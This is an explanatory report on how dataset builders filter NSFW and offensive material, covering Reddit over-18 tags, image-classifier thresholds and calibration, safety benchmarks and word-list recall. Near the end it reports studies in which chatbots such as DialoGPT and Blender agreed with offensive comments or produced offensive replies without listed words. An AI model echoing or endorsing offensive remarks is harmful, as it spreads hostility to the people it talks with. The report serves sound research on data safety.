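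RedCaps's classifier checks imply that about 1,370 NSFW images got past both the choice of communities and the over-18 tags. Calculating the tags' recall also requires the number of NSFW posts in those communities that did have a tag, which RedCaps does not report. If there were 10,000, the tags caught 88% of the NSFW posts, and if there were 1,000, they caught 42%. The team must have had this number at some point, or could have counted the posts, and could have published it by adding one row to a table.

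*NSFW on Reddit* (2023), a survey by the Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult industry, asked people who post adult content about their profiles. Among those with a profile marked NSFW, 70% had marked it themselves, 21% said Reddit's staff had done it, and 9% weren't sure. The survey had only 163 respondents, who chose to take part, and a profile label isn't the same as a tag on a post. But if even people who post adult content as a business don't always apply the label themselves, occasional posters may be less reliable.

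Reddit users also have reasons to leave off the over-18 tag. According to the Free Speech Coalition, Reddit removed adult content from its main feed of popular posts in 2021 and began hiding it from searches by default, so a user who wants an audience for a borderline picture does better without the tag. In 2022, Reddit introduced a tool that automatically tags suspected NSFW content. RedCaps's posts end in 2020, so its tags predate the tool, but a newer dataset with the same rule would rely partly on automatic tags.

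In 2023 many Reddit communities changed their tags for reasons unrelated to nudity. Moderators were protesting the charges Reddit had announced for its API, the interface through which outside software reads the site. A community marked NSFW can't carry advertisements, so some moderators applied the label to cut into Reddit's revenue (The Washington Times, 2023). More than 1,000 popular communities either went private or turned on the NSFW label, according to EMARKETER's *Reddit takes steps to avoid user blackouts, protecting ad space*.

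The protest reached two of the largest sources of RedCaps. Tech Newsday's *Subreddit “r/pics” goes NSFW as part of Reddit protest* (2023) reported that "pics", with over 30 million users, had switched to an NSFW label. Its moderators had earlier restricted it to photographs of the comedian John Oliver. Engadget's *Popular subreddits welcomed porn content to protest Reddit's API changes* reported that "mildlyinteresting", which had always prohibited pornography, was among several communities that began to allow NSFW posts.

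The 2023 protest did not affect RedCaps, because its posts are older. Anyone who extended the dataset to 2023 could discard harmless pictures of a comedian because one community had an over-18 tag, and admit pornography from another, "mildlyinteresting", because it was on a list of safe sources. The simplest precaution is to leave out the weeks of the protest.

Reddit called incorrect NSFW labels a violation of its rules and removed some moderators. In 2024 it began requiring moderators to ask permission before switching a community to NSFW, Knobloch reported in *Reaction to protests*. Communities that have fewer than 5,000 members or are less than 30 days old are exempt. The requirement should make community tags more stable, but it doesn't apply to individual posts.

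Age checks have since made the tag matter more to readers. Until July 2025, people only had to declare their age to see NSFW material, according to Reed Smith's *UK ramps up underage user restrictions and enforcement*, a law firm's summary of a regulator's findings. UK users now have to prove it with a selfie or photo ID. 404 Media's *UK Users Need to Post Selfie or Photo ID* found that the checks also apply to non-sexual communities that share news and footage of wars. EFF, a digital rights group, reported that some UK moderators, whose job includes deciding what to tag, had trouble viewing NSFW submissions.

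The effect of age checks on the accuracy of tags is hard to predict. People who post have one more reason to avoid the tag, since it now turns some readers away, while moderators may apply it more cautiously to comply with the law. No one has published a comparison of tags before and after the checks began. The checks are also spreading. In *Reddit is expanding age verification and working on parental controls*, Bell (2026) reports an expansion in December 2026. Moderation is changing too. In *Reddit expands test of moderation tools*, Hutchinson (2026) describes a wider trial of an AI-powered tool for subreddit managers. Park and colleagues' figures from 2020 may no longer describe the site.

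### What happens to a post after collection

A post collected within an hour of going up may have no over-18 tag because no moderator has seen it yet. Moderators often respond to reports rather than check every post in advance. RedCaps's six-month wait should catch most late tags, but Reddit can take much longer than that to act against a whole community.

Some archives save posts soon after they appear and keep them after Reddit has removed the originals, including posts from banned communities. If a builder collects from these archives and relies on the archived over-18 tags without checking the live posts, waiting before collecting has no benefit.

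RedCaps consists of links, so its contents can also change after publication. If Reddit hosts a post's picture, the post drops out when its author deletes it. But The Markup found in 2021 that when a moderator removed a post, Reddit took it off the community's page and left the image online, so a dataset's link to the picture could still work. Some of RedCaps's pictures are on Imgur or Flickr, and deleting a Reddit post doesn't by itself delete those.

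Image hosts also remove material themselves. Imgur announced in 2023 that it would ban all sexually explicit content, which may have removed some of the NSFW images left in RedCaps. Links can also stop working quickly for many other reasons. About 51% of the YouTube videos that Singh and colleagues had collected from Reddit were private, unlisted or gone by the time they built their dataset. Anyone who downloaded the files before a link broke still has them.

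If a moderator marks a post NSFW after RedCaps has included it, the link to the picture still works. The dataset's file of links and captions doesn't change unless its builders check every post again and publish a new version. Software could check the tags on all 12 million posts with far less work than reviewing the pictures, but it would need access to Reddit's current data.

Reddit's data is becoming harder to access. Reddit stopped supplying NSFW content through its API in 2023, so dataset builders who collect posts that way may never see the tagged ones and can't count them to estimate how well the tags work. Reddit's terms prohibit scraping without written consent, and Scripps News' *Reddit will soon require users to log in to access its content* (2026) reported in November that even ordinary readers would soon need an account.

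## What does an image classifier with a low threshold catch?

The image classifier is the first layer to check the picture itself, after posts have been filtered by community and over-18 tag. RedCaps and MPChat used the same free model, RedCaps with a threshold of 0.9 and MPChat with 0.031. A lower threshold catches more pornography, but where pornography is already rare, almost all the extra images it removes are harmless.

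### The five-category model

Gant Laborde, a technologist at the software company Infinite Red, built the model and explained how in a tutorial. The starting point was InceptionV3, a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Laborde replaced its last layer with three small new ones, ending in one output for each of five categories. PyPI's *NSFW Detection Machine Learning Model*, the download page for the software, defines them roughly as follows:

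- "Drawings" are harmless drawings, including anime.
- "Hentai" covers pornographic drawings.
- "Neutral" covers harmless pictures of other kinds.
- "Porn" covers pornographic images and sexual acts.
- "Sexy" covers sexually explicit images that aren't pornography.

The last layer produces five raw numbers, z₁ to z₅, and a function called softmax turns them into scores:

score for category i = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + e^(z₃) + e^(z₄) + e^(z₅))

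The five scores are positive and add up to one, so a higher score for one category means a lower total for the other four.

Laborde's first version put 87% of test images in the right category. Retraining some of the deeper layers raised this to 91%. Laborde then used the model to find mislabelled training images, which reduced the number to check from 300,000 to around 5,400. After users of a public demo reported further mistakes, including a tendency to flag women too readily, another round of retraining raised accuracy to 93%.

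Scripts by the data scientist Alexander Kim collected the training images, mainly from subreddits chosen for each category. A picture's label therefore depends on the community where someone posted it, and nobody judged each picture individually. Synced's *NSFW Dataset Removes Humans From Content Review* describes the five categories as "loosely defined", and Kim warns in his notes, reproduced on ecosyste.ms' *NSFW Data Scraper*, that "the dataset is noisy". Some of the model's apparent errors probably come from wrong labels in the data, and the model probably learned from some wrong labels too.

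The 93% figure is a poor guide to how the model performs on a dataset like RedCaps. By default, Kim's scripts set aside 2,000 images per category for testing, so two-fifths of such a test set is "porn" or "hentai". By the time the classifier ran on RedCaps, only about one image in 10,000 was NSFW.

Accuracy also varies a lot between collections. *State-of-the-Art in Nudity Classification* (2023) trained and tested the same type of network on three of them and got 86%, 95% and 99%. Two of the collections had a "sexy" category, and in both it was the hardest one. The measure was the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R into one number between 0 and 1:

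F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In the larger set of categories, "sexy" scored 0.91, while the other four scored between 0.95 and 0.97. In the other collection, "sexy" scored 0.80, compared with 0.88 for "nude" and 0.95 for "safe".

### Removing only "porn" and "hentai"

RedCaps and MPChat both ignored the "sexy" score. According to Synced, that category includes nude photographs and Playboy pictures, but also bikinis and beach volleyball. Ignoring the score therefore leaves some nudity in a dataset, but filtering on it would also remove holiday and sports pictures. The RedCaps reviewers found one NSFW image, a picture of bare buttocks. It would fit the "sexy" category, though Desai and colleagues don't give its scores.

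Other projects count "sexy" as NSFW. *Large image datasets* (2020) used a smaller version of the same model to look for problem pictures in ImageNet, and added the "hentai", "porn" and "sexy" scores together. It then averaged the totals within each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes to find classes whose images people should label by hand. The classifier's errors do less harm in this use, because a wrong score takes up some of a reviewer's time but doesn't delete anything.

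The scores add up to one, so ignoring a category also changes what a threshold means. The PyPI page gives the model's output for two sample pictures, without showing them. The table adds what three different rules would do with each:

| | Picture A | Picture B |
|---|---|---|
| Drawings | 0.851 | 0.004 |
| Hentai | 0.148 | 0.013 |
| Neutral | 0.000 | 0.018 |
| Porn | 0.001 | 0.443 |
| Sexy | 0.000 | 0.521 |
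| "Porn" or "hentai" at 0.9 or more (RedCaps) | keep | keep |
| "Porn" or "hentai" at 0.031 or more (MPChat) | remove | remove |
| "Porn", "hentai" and "sexy" adding up to 0.9 or more | keep | remove |

Picture A is probably a harmless drawing. Picture B is almost certainly sexual, since the two harmless categories together get only about 2%. The RedCaps rule keeps picture B because the model splits the rest between "porn" and "sexy", and neither reaches 0.9. The MPChat rule removes both pictures. A low threshold on "porn" partly makes up for ignoring "sexy", because many nude pictures will score at least a few hundredths for "porn".

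MPChat's exact rule is unclear. Ahn and colleagues write that they discarded images "classified into" porn or hentai with a confidence of at least 0.031. The more natural reading is that they compared this threshold directly with the "porn" and "hentai" scores. But "classified into" could also mean that the category had the highest of the five scores. In that case the threshold had no effect, because the highest of five numbers that add up to one is always at least 0.2. The filter would then be much less strict than it looks, and both sample pictures would stay.

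### Rare images and false alarms

Take an invented collection of one million images, of which 100 are harmful. That is close to the estimated share in RedCaps just before the classifier ran. Suppose that lowering the threshold raises recall from 80% to 95% and the false positive rate from 0.6% to 5%:

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful images removed | 80 | 95 |
| Harmless images removed | 5,999 | 49,995 |
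| Precision | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Harmful images left | 20 | 5 |

The lower threshold removes 15 more harmful images and about 44,000 more harmless ones, or about 2,900 harmless images for each extra harmful one. This may be acceptable for a collection of dog and plant photographs, since removing 50,000 pictures from a million still leaves plenty. It is less acceptable if the lost pictures are mostly of one kind. Desai and colleagues report that most of the false alarms in RedCaps were pictures with pink and beige colours.

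The high-threshold column resembles RedCaps, where reviewers found that 1.3% of the flagged images were NSFW. Some real classifiers perform like the low-threshold column, though it is not an estimate for MPChat, whose false positive rate nobody has published. *LAION-5B* (2022), which introduced the collection of the same name, describes a five-category classifier that caught 96.45% of NSFW images, with "sexy" counted as NSFW, and wrongly flagged 7.96% of safe ones. On the invented million images, it would remove 96 harmful images and almost 80,000 harmless ones, a precision of 0.12%.

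Rearranging the earlier formula for precision, with h for the harmful share of the source, r for recall and f for the false positive rate, shows how good a classifier would have to be:

precision / (1 − precision) = h / (1 − h) × r / f

If 100 images per million are harmful, there are about 10,000 harmless images for every harmful one. For half of the removals to be correct, the classifier's recall would have to be about 10,000 times its false positive rate. With 80% recall, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless image in 12,500. The RedCaps classifier wrongly flagged about one in 150, even at a threshold of 0.9.

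### Why a score of 0.031 isn't a 3.1% chance

MPChat's threshold of 0.031 would remove every image with at least a 3.1% chance of being pornography only if the model were calibrated. In a calibrated model, about 3.1% of the images with a "porn" score of 0.031 really are porn, and the same holds for every other score.

The RedCaps check shows that the model is badly calibrated for Reddit photographs. If its scores were true probabilities, at least 90% of the images with scores of 0.9 or more would have been pornographic, but the reviewers judged only 1.3% of them to be NSFW.

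Much of the gap comes from the training data. A model that learns from a collection in which every fifth picture is porn will give scores suited to that mix, and will overestimate wherever porn is rarer. If the model is calibrated on its training mix, and if porn and harmless pictures each look much the same in the new source, the correction is:

true odds = odds from the score × (odds of porn in the new source / odds of porn in training)

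Odds here are the probability of porn divided by the probability of anything else. Suppose that porn made up 20% of the training images, which is odds of 0.25, and makes up 100 per million of the new source, which is odds of about 0.0001. The correction then divides the odds by 2,500:

- A score of 0.9 has odds of 9, which become 0.0036. The chance of porn is about 0.4%.
- A score of 0.031 has odds of 0.032, which become 0.000013. The chance of porn is about 13 in a million.

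In this example, a picture that scores exactly 0.031 is less likely to be porn than a random picture from the new source, where 100 in a million are porn. The score is well below the 20% share of porn in training, so it is evidence that the picture is harmless. These figures are not estimates for MPChat, because the real training mix was different and its labels were noisy, but they show how misleading the score can be.

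A badly calibrated score can still be useful for ranking. If pornographic pictures mostly score higher than harmless ones, some threshold will separate them fairly well, but the builder has to find it by looking at images from the actual source. The usual way is to sample images from each band of scores, have people label them, and see where the harmful ones become rare. Aubin and colleagues did part of this for MONET. They tuned their own detector's threshold by hand and published example images from bands of scores on either side of it. Images just past the threshold were only mildly unsafe, and the change from safe to explicit was so gradual that no threshold is obviously the right one. For a second detector they used the threshold its makers recommended, and the third outputs only yes or no, so it has no threshold to set.

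### How DataComp settled on 0.1

Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) explain in unusual detail in *DATACOMP* how they chose their thresholds. They built CommonPool, which contains 12.8 billion image and text pairs from the Common Crawl archive, so that researchers could compare ways of selecting training data. They chose a threshold of 0.1 for both images and captions, and the two filters together removed about 19% of the 16.8 billion pairs they had downloaded.

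Their image classifier works on features from CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a form that software can compare. They trained it on the 682,000 images that LAION had gathered for its own classifier, and it was right on 97.4% of a held-out test set. To choose the threshold, they ran it on 40,000 random images from their pool and compared the results with SafeSearch, Google's commercial detector of explicit images:

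| Threshold | Images their classifier flagged | Images Google flagged as adult |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.4% | 3.5% |
| 0.2 | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| 0.3 | 7.2% | 3.5% |

Gadre and colleagues set their classifier's threshold at 0.1 because this gave high recall relative to Google's labels, although they don't report the recall figure. At that threshold, their classifier flagged about four times as many images as Google's did. They also looked at the images that Google rated as "racy". These were harmless, suggestive without being explicit, or images that Google had already labelled as adult.

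Using another classifier as the standard is easy, but it can't reveal images that both classifiers miss. The published figures also contain an error. They give a false positive rate of 3.6% relative to Google at a threshold of 0.1. But if the classifier flags 14.4% of images at that threshold and Google flags 3.5%, the classifier must flag at least 10.9% of all images that Google doesn't. As a share of the images Google doesn't flag, that is more than 11%.

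Another column lists the number of "true positives" found by manual review, two at a threshold of 0.1 and three at 0.3. The paper doesn't define the term, but since the number rises with the threshold, it probably counts explicit images that the classifier missed. If so, two missed images in 40,000 would mean roughly 640,000 in a pool of 12.8 billion, with a 95% interval from about 80,000 to 2.3 million.

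For the captions, the team used Detoxify, a language model that scores text for toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, identity attacks, insults, threats and sexual explicitness. They dropped an image-caption pair if any of the seven scores passed 0.1. They had no correct labels to compare against, so they spot-checked captions from a random sample of one million at different thresholds. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 would have raised the share of captions flagged as insults from 1.4% to 35%, and the share flagged as obscene from 0.8% to 33%.

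Gadre and colleagues acknowledge that some NSFW captions still passed at a threshold of 0.1. The model had trouble with innuendo, acronyms and text in several languages. They didn't count the captions that passed, so the number is unknown. They didn't lower the threshold further because that would have removed far too much harmless text.

### Comparing thresholds between projects

Thresholds in published work range from 0.031 to 0.9. *MEMECAP* (Hwang and Shwartz, 2023) collected memes from Reddit and removed those whose "unsafe" score from the NudeNet classifier was above 0.9. *SHIFT* (2026), a study of image generators, also used NudeNet but set the threshold at 0.6, while *Haste Makes Waste?* used NudeNet's default of 0.2.

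| Dataset or study | Classifier | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| MPChat | five-category InceptionV3 | 0.031 |
| CommonPool | CLIP-based classifier | 0.1 |
| *Haste Makes Waste?* | NudeNet body-part detector | 0.2 |
| *SHIFT* | NudeNet body-part detector | 0.6 |
| Hwang and Shwartz | NudeNet whole-image classifier | 0.9 |
| RedCaps | five-category InceptionV3 | 0.9 |

MPChat and RedCaps use the same scores from the same model, so their rules can be compared directly, and MPChat's is stricter. Few other comparisons in the table are reliable. The five-category model gives each image five scores that add up to one, while a score from NudeNet's detector is its confidence that it has found a particular body part in a particular area of the image. The name "NudeNet" also refers to two tools, one that scores the whole image and one that looks for body parts.

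The list of categories can matter more than the threshold. *SHIFT* counted exposed feet, armpits and bellies as detections, while *Haste Makes Waste?* counted only explicit nudity. A barefoot person on a beach could be flagged at a threshold of 0.6 in the first study but not at 0.2 in the second.

Some tools use several levels instead of a single cut-off. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) describes a classifier from the image company Freepik, trained on 100,000 images with synthetic labels, that sorts pictures into "neutral", "low", "medium" and "high". A builder can choose which levels to keep. That choice is easier to explain than a decimal threshold, but it still depends on where Freepik set the boundaries between levels.

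Builders can also publish the scores and let users choose what to filter out. *DiffusionDB* (2022) did this for a large collection of AI-generated pictures and their prompts. It scored the pictures with LAION's classifier, adding together the scores for the three sexual categories. In a check against human labels, precision was 32% and recall was 97%, but "adjusted" recall was only 30%. The adjustment presumably weights missed images to reflect the whole collection, where unflagged images are far more common than in the labelled sample.

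### UnsafeBench and AI-generated images

*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared classifiers on the same set of images across many kinds of harm. The classifiers are now old, but several are still used as filters, and the pattern of weaknesses is still informative.

The team turned 11 categories of unsafe image from OpenAI's content policy for its image generator into 158 search terms. They used these to find real pictures in LAION-5B and AI-generated ones on Lexica, a public gallery. Three of the researchers labelled the results, and the third decided where the first two disagreed. After they set aside images that nobody could judge, 6,098 safe and 4,048 unsafe images remained. Agreement between the labellers was moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), so no classifier could have matched the labels perfectly.

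One study tested five conventional classifiers and three vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and answer in words. Sexual and shocking images were the easiest to detect, with average F1 scores close to 0.8. Hate, harassment and self-harm averaged below 0.5, and most of the conventional classifiers don't cover these categories.

In 2024, even the broader tools weren't reliable at finding offensive images. The best F1 score for hateful images was 0.53, from the CLIP-based classifier Q16, which caught 69% of them and wrongly flagged 17% of the safe images. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model at the time, caught 86% of the hateful images but wrongly flagged 43% of the safe ones. Both missed the same 58 hateful images, some of which contained neo-Nazi or antisemitic symbols.

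Several classifiers also did worse on AI-generated pictures than on real ones. These are the F1 scores for sexual images:

| Classifier | Real images | AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's safety filter | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| LAION's NSFW detector | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| NudeNet | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4V | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| MultiHeaded, trained on AI-generated images | 0.69 | 0.82 |

MultiHeaded's opposite result suggests that the training images are a large part of the explanation. Among the misclassified images, Qu and colleagues noticed many painterly nudes and many grids of four or nine small pictures. To test whether these features caused the errors, they took real unsafe images that the classifiers had detected, redrew them in an increasingly strong oil-painting style, and rearranged them as grids. The classifiers generally detected a smaller share as the style became stronger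 or the grids larger. The experiment was small, with 17 originals and 153 variations, but it changed one feature at a time.

RedCaps stops at 2020, so it should contain very few AI-generated images. Someone who extended it to the present would collect many more, but the five-category model was trained on pictures posted by about early 2019.

The benchmark's F1 scores don't apply directly to dataset filtering. About 40% of its images are unsafe, which makes precision far higher than it would be on a typical web source. But its safe images turned up in searches for unsafe terms, which probably makes them harder to classify than ordinary photographs.

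### Newer classifiers

Newer image filters often build on vision-language models, which can follow a policy written in words and apply a new category without retraining. In *SAFEVISION*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained a model of this kind that can also explain its decisions. It classified 92.0% of images correctly on one of their test sets and 91.3% on another, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o by 8.6% and 15.5%. It was also more than 16 times as fast as GPT-4o.

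Those accuracy figures don't show how many unsafe images the model missed. The first test set may also be too easy, because Xu and colleagues kept only images that four vision-language models all assigned to the same harmful category, which removes most of the borderline cases. The second set is harder. It contains 2,863 hand-labelled images, about three-quarters of them AI-generated.

Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues (2026), in *KidsNanny*, do report recall. They work for the company that makes KidsNanny, a commercial filter for child safety, and they ran the comparison themselves, so the results for their own product deserve some caution. They tested seven systems on the 1,054 images in UnsafeBench's sexual category, 683 of them unsafe. The false positive rates in the table follow from their other figures:

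| System | Recall | Precision | False positive rate | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falconsai | 41% | 91% | 7% | 7 ms |
| AdamCodd | 68% | 81% | 29% | 7 ms |
| Freepik | 76% | 87% | 21% | 16 ms |
| NudeNet | 78% | 74% | 51% | 35 ms |
| LlavaGuard (vision-language) | 83% | 86% | 25% | 4,138 ms |
| KidsNanny, full system | 89% | 83% | 33% | 120 ms |
| ShieldGemma 2 (vision-language) | 94% | 65% | 93% | 1,136 ms |

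Google's ShieldGemma 2 has the highest recall, but only because it flagged nearly every image. Its precision was 65%, which is what flagging images at random would give, since 65% of the test images were unsafe. The test settings may be at fault. On the 257 test images with both visual content and embedded text, the paper reports a recall of 40% for ShieldGemma 2. That means it missed 93 unsafe images, but its recall on the whole set means it missed at most 44. The two results can't come from the same settings, and neither is a good guide to what the model can do.

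LlavaGuard is a fairer example of a vision-language filter. It missed 17% of the unsafe images, compared with 24% for Freepik's much smaller classifier, and its precision was about the same.

Panchal and colleagues also ran the systems on 11,685 ordinary pictures without people, and every system correctly passed about 99% of them. The systems did much worse on UnsafeBench's difficult safe images, but a false positive rate of 1% is still high for a source like RedCaps. With 100 harmful images per million, a filter with LlavaGuard's recall would remove 83 of them and about 10,000 harmless ones, for a precision of 0.8%. A newer model doesn't solve this base-rate problem unless its false positive rate is much lower.

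Speed limits how builders can use the larger models. At the times in the table, Freepik's classifier would take about 52 hours to process 12 million images on one graphics card, and LlavaGuard would take about 13,800 hours, although processing images in batches would shorten both. Builders can save time by running the slow model only on images that a fast one has flagged. LlavaGuard would take about 100 hours to check the 87,000 images that RedCaps removed as NSFW. This could return many harmless pictures to the dataset, but it would not catch the NSFW pictures that the fast classifier missed.

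## What do word lists catch in captions and dialogue?

Word lists catch swearing and sexual vocabulary but miss most hostility expressed in ordinary words. RedCaps and MPChat don't report how much their lists missed, but studies of Reddit comments and web pages give a rough idea.

### How the filter works

The software first normalises the text, for example by lowercasing it, so that trivial differences don't prevent a match. It then compares the text with every entry on the list. If it finds a match in a caption, it drops the caption and its picture. In a dialogue dataset, it usually drops the whole conversation, because deleting one comment would leave its replies without context.

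Normalising lets "Idiot" match "idiot", but it can also hide text from the filter. Because RedCaps strips non-Latin characters, a caption entirely in Russian becomes an empty string, which can't match anything. RedCaps kept about 12,000 pairs with empty captions, or 0.1%. Most of these captions are probably harmless, but their original wording is still in the dataset.

The RedCaps list comes from Shutterstock, a stock photo company. Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012) covers 28 languages and regional variants, though the subreddits in RedCaps are all mainly in English. The company compiled the list to clean up its search suggestions and recommendations, and chose entries by asking "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" That question makes sense for a photo site, but it is different from asking whether a caption insults somebody.

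Nobody maintains the Shutterstock list any more, according to *LDNOOBW V2*, a successor that merges many such lists. V2 has over 50,000 words in 75 languages, though its compilers still want native speakers to review them.

MPChat used *profanity-filter*, a free software package for English and Russian. Its English list comes from another programmer's project, and its documentation doesn't give the number of entries. The basic version reduces words to their dictionary form, so a plural should match a singular entry. An optional "deep analysis" also finds distorted spellings by counting the letter additions, deletions and replacements needed to turn a word into a listed one. It skips ordinary dictionary words that contain a listed word. Ahn and colleagues don't mention using deep analysis, which needs extra software.

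### Mostly sexual words

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran the Shutterstock list on sentences mentioning real people, taken from about 500,000 Common Crawl pages. The list's five most frequent matches included "sex", "porn" and "nude". The top matches for a list of terms from HateBase, a hate speech database, included "slave" and "blacks", but also "married to" and "of white", which are usually innocent.

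The Shutterstock list flagged several times as many sentences as the HateBase list, which shows that two reasonable-looking lists can remove very different material. Nobody judged the flagged sentences by hand, so the counts don't show which list was more accurate.

Desai and colleagues used their list to reduce derogatory language and harmful stereotypes in RedCaps. It seems poorly suited to this, since a caption can express a stereotype without using a sexual or obscene word. It may also have duplicated some of the filtering by over-18 tags, which had already removed many sexual posts.

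### What the lists miss

The documentation for *profanity-filter* warns that it can't detect offensive phrases made of decent words. Such phrases are only part of the problem, as these invented examples show:

| Type of miss | Mild example | Why the list misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Hostility without listed words | "Everyone was happier before you joined." | every word is ordinary |
| Stereotype | "She parks well for a woman." | it is worded as a compliment |
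| Coded term | forum members call a group they dislike "tourists" | the word has an innocent meaning |
| Altered spelling | an insult with a letter missing | the text no longer matches the entry |
| Another language | "Du Esel" (German for "you donkey") | the list covers only English |
| Agreement | "So true", in reply to an insult | the offence is in the earlier comment |

A longer list helps with some of these. Deep analysis can catch many altered spellings, and a German list would catch some German insults. But adding "tourists" would delete many holiday captions, and no entry could catch "So true" without also removing harmless uses of the phrase.

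Translating an English list is also unreliable. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), a set of test sentences in ten languages, leaves out slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed and slurs with an innocent second meaning. Its English predecessor included both, but most of the ten languages had no direct equivalents.

### Tests with hateful sentences

The English predecessor shows how unevenly automatic filters handle different types of hate. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, wrote 3,728 short test sentences, about two-thirds of them hateful, and sorted them into 29 types. They tested several classifiers, including two commercial ones: SiftNinja, and Google's Perspective, which gives text a score for toxicity. The table gives the share of hateful sentences that each one caught:

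| Type of hateful sentence | SiftNinja | Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Open dislike of a group | 8% | 99% |
| Implied contempt, without an explicit insult | 0% | 85% |
| Hate with a slur | 50% | 66% |
| Hate with a swear word | 1% | 100% |
| Hate with altered spelling (five types) | 0% to 23% | 68% to 89% |

SiftNinja caught half of the sentences with slurs and almost nothing else, much as a short list of slurs might, though Röttger and colleagues don't explain how SiftNinja works. Perspective did far better, but it also flagged nearly all the sentences that rejected hate, such as those saying that no member of a group deserves to die.

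These products are from 2020. The test is also easier than real conversation in some ways, because Röttger and colleagues kept only sentences that were clear without context and left out humour, since people disagree about when a joke is hateful. At least four of five annotators agreed on the label of every sentence in the test. Reddit captions and comments are often much less clear.

### How much offensive text contains a listed word?

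In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) give the best available estimate of a word list's recall on Reddit. They collected 2,000 Reddit threads from 2019 and added two replies to each, one from GPT-3, a large general-purpose model from OpenAI, and one from DialoGPT. DialoGPT is a smaller chatbot trained on 147 million Reddit threads, after its builders removed threads containing offensive phrases. Five paid workers labelled each thread, and a comment counted as offensive if at least two of them thought so.

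The researchers then checked the offensive replies against a list of 378 words, phrases and patterns, about as long as the one RedCaps used:

| Who or what wrote the reply | Share of offensive replies with a listed word |
|---|---|
| Reddit users | 66.5% |
| GPT-3 | 39.6% |
| DialoGPT | 3.4% |

A list of this kind would therefore have caught about two-thirds of the offensive replies by Reddit users. The share is probably lower in ordinary threads. Baheti and colleagues chose half of their threads because a classifier was confident that the last comment was offensive, and such comments may well contain more swearing than average. They also took half of the threads from subreddits known to be toxic.

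The earlier estimate, based on Reddit's average, was 1,800 norm-breaking utterances. If MPChat's list also caught two-thirds of them, about 600 would remain. This figure is rough because some of Reddit's norms don't concern offensive language.

When a word list is the main safeguard, a model can still produce offensive replies that contain no listed words. The workers judged 179 of DialoGPT's 2,000 replies offensive, but only six contained a listed word. Removing offensive phrases from the training data probably explains much of the low share of profanity, though the two models differ in many other ways. Anyone who checked DialoGPT's replies with a similar list would have flagged almost none of them.

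Hateful text without explicit words is also easy to produce in bulk. For *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half of them toxic and half harmless. About 97% of the toxic statements contain no profanity or slurs. Human reviewers checked a sample and judged 94.5% of the toxic statements in it to be hate speech.

The 97% doesn't show how common such statements are online, because the researchers designed their prompts to avoid explicit language. They also report that the share of texts without explicit words ranges from 26% to 99% across ten other collections, most of them from social media and forums. These figures include harmless texts and depend heavily on how people found the material. In a Twitter collection built by keyword search, only 30% of the texts lacked explicit words, compared with 99% in a Reddit collection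 of subtle slights. Word lists will naturally seem to work well on hate speech that researchers found by searching for listed words.

### What remains in filtered web pages

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) compared raw Common Crawl pages with C4, a cleaned collection filtered partly with the Shutterstock list. GPT-4o labeled one million pages from each source, separating harmful pages from those that only discuss a harmful subject, such as news reports and medical advice.

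| Harmful pages | Common Crawl | C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| Hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Misinformation and bias | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Self-harm | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Any of these | 4.1% | 2.1% |

The share of sexual pages was about three-quarters lower in C4, but the share of hateful and violent pages was no lower. This fits the evidence that the Shutterstock list mostly matches sexual words. About one in 50 C4 pages was still harmful in some way.

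The comparison doesn't isolate the list's effect, because C4's other filters also changed the mix of pages. For example, they removed many shopping sites, so news and health pages made up a larger share of the total. GPT-4o also sometimes confused reports of hateful remarks with pages that endorse them. With more news in C4, such mistakes could explain the small rise from 0.2% to 0.3%. A proper test would be to run the list alone on a fixed set of pages and have people label what it kept.

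Mendu and colleagues described similar keyword filtering in FineWeb, a newer collection, and found that 3.9% of its pages were harmful. Web pages are much longer than captions, so none of these rates applies directly to RedCaps.

### Why conversations are harder than captions

The meaning of a comment often depends on the comments before it. Baheti and colleagues had workers label whether each reply was offensive and whether it agreed with earlier comments. Reddit users agreed with 41.6% of offensive comments and 12.9% of safe ones, possibly because people who dislike an offensive remark often don't answer it.

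Both language models were also almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. In a separate check of 250 offensive threads, people judged that DialoGPT agreed with the last comment 21% of the time. Blender, a Facebook chatbot with extra training on polite conversations, agreed 26% of the time, even though fewer of its replies were offensive (14%, against DialoGPT's 26%). It often began its replies with a friendly phrase such as "I know right?", which no word list would flag.

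Dropping whole conversations partly solves this problem, because when an insult contains a listed word, the filter also removes the replies that agree with it. Otherwise, both stay in the dataset, and a chatbot can learn from the pair.

The length of a conversation also matters. If each comment has probability p of containing a listed word, and comments are independent, the probability that a conversation of n comments contains at least one is:

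1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each caption or comment has a 1% chance of containing a listed word, the filter would drop 1% of single captions but 18% of 20-comment conversations. The real figure for long conversations is probably lower, because swearing tends to cluster in particular threads. The filter still removes a larger share of long conversations than of short ones, and most of the comments in the conversations it removes may be harmless.

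A word list is also more likely to catch a quarrel in a long thread. If each offensive comment has a two-thirds chance of containing a listed word, a thread with two offensive comments has an 89% chance of containing at least one. Dropping the whole thread then removes any subtler insults in it. A single snide remark in an otherwise friendly conversation is more likely to get through.

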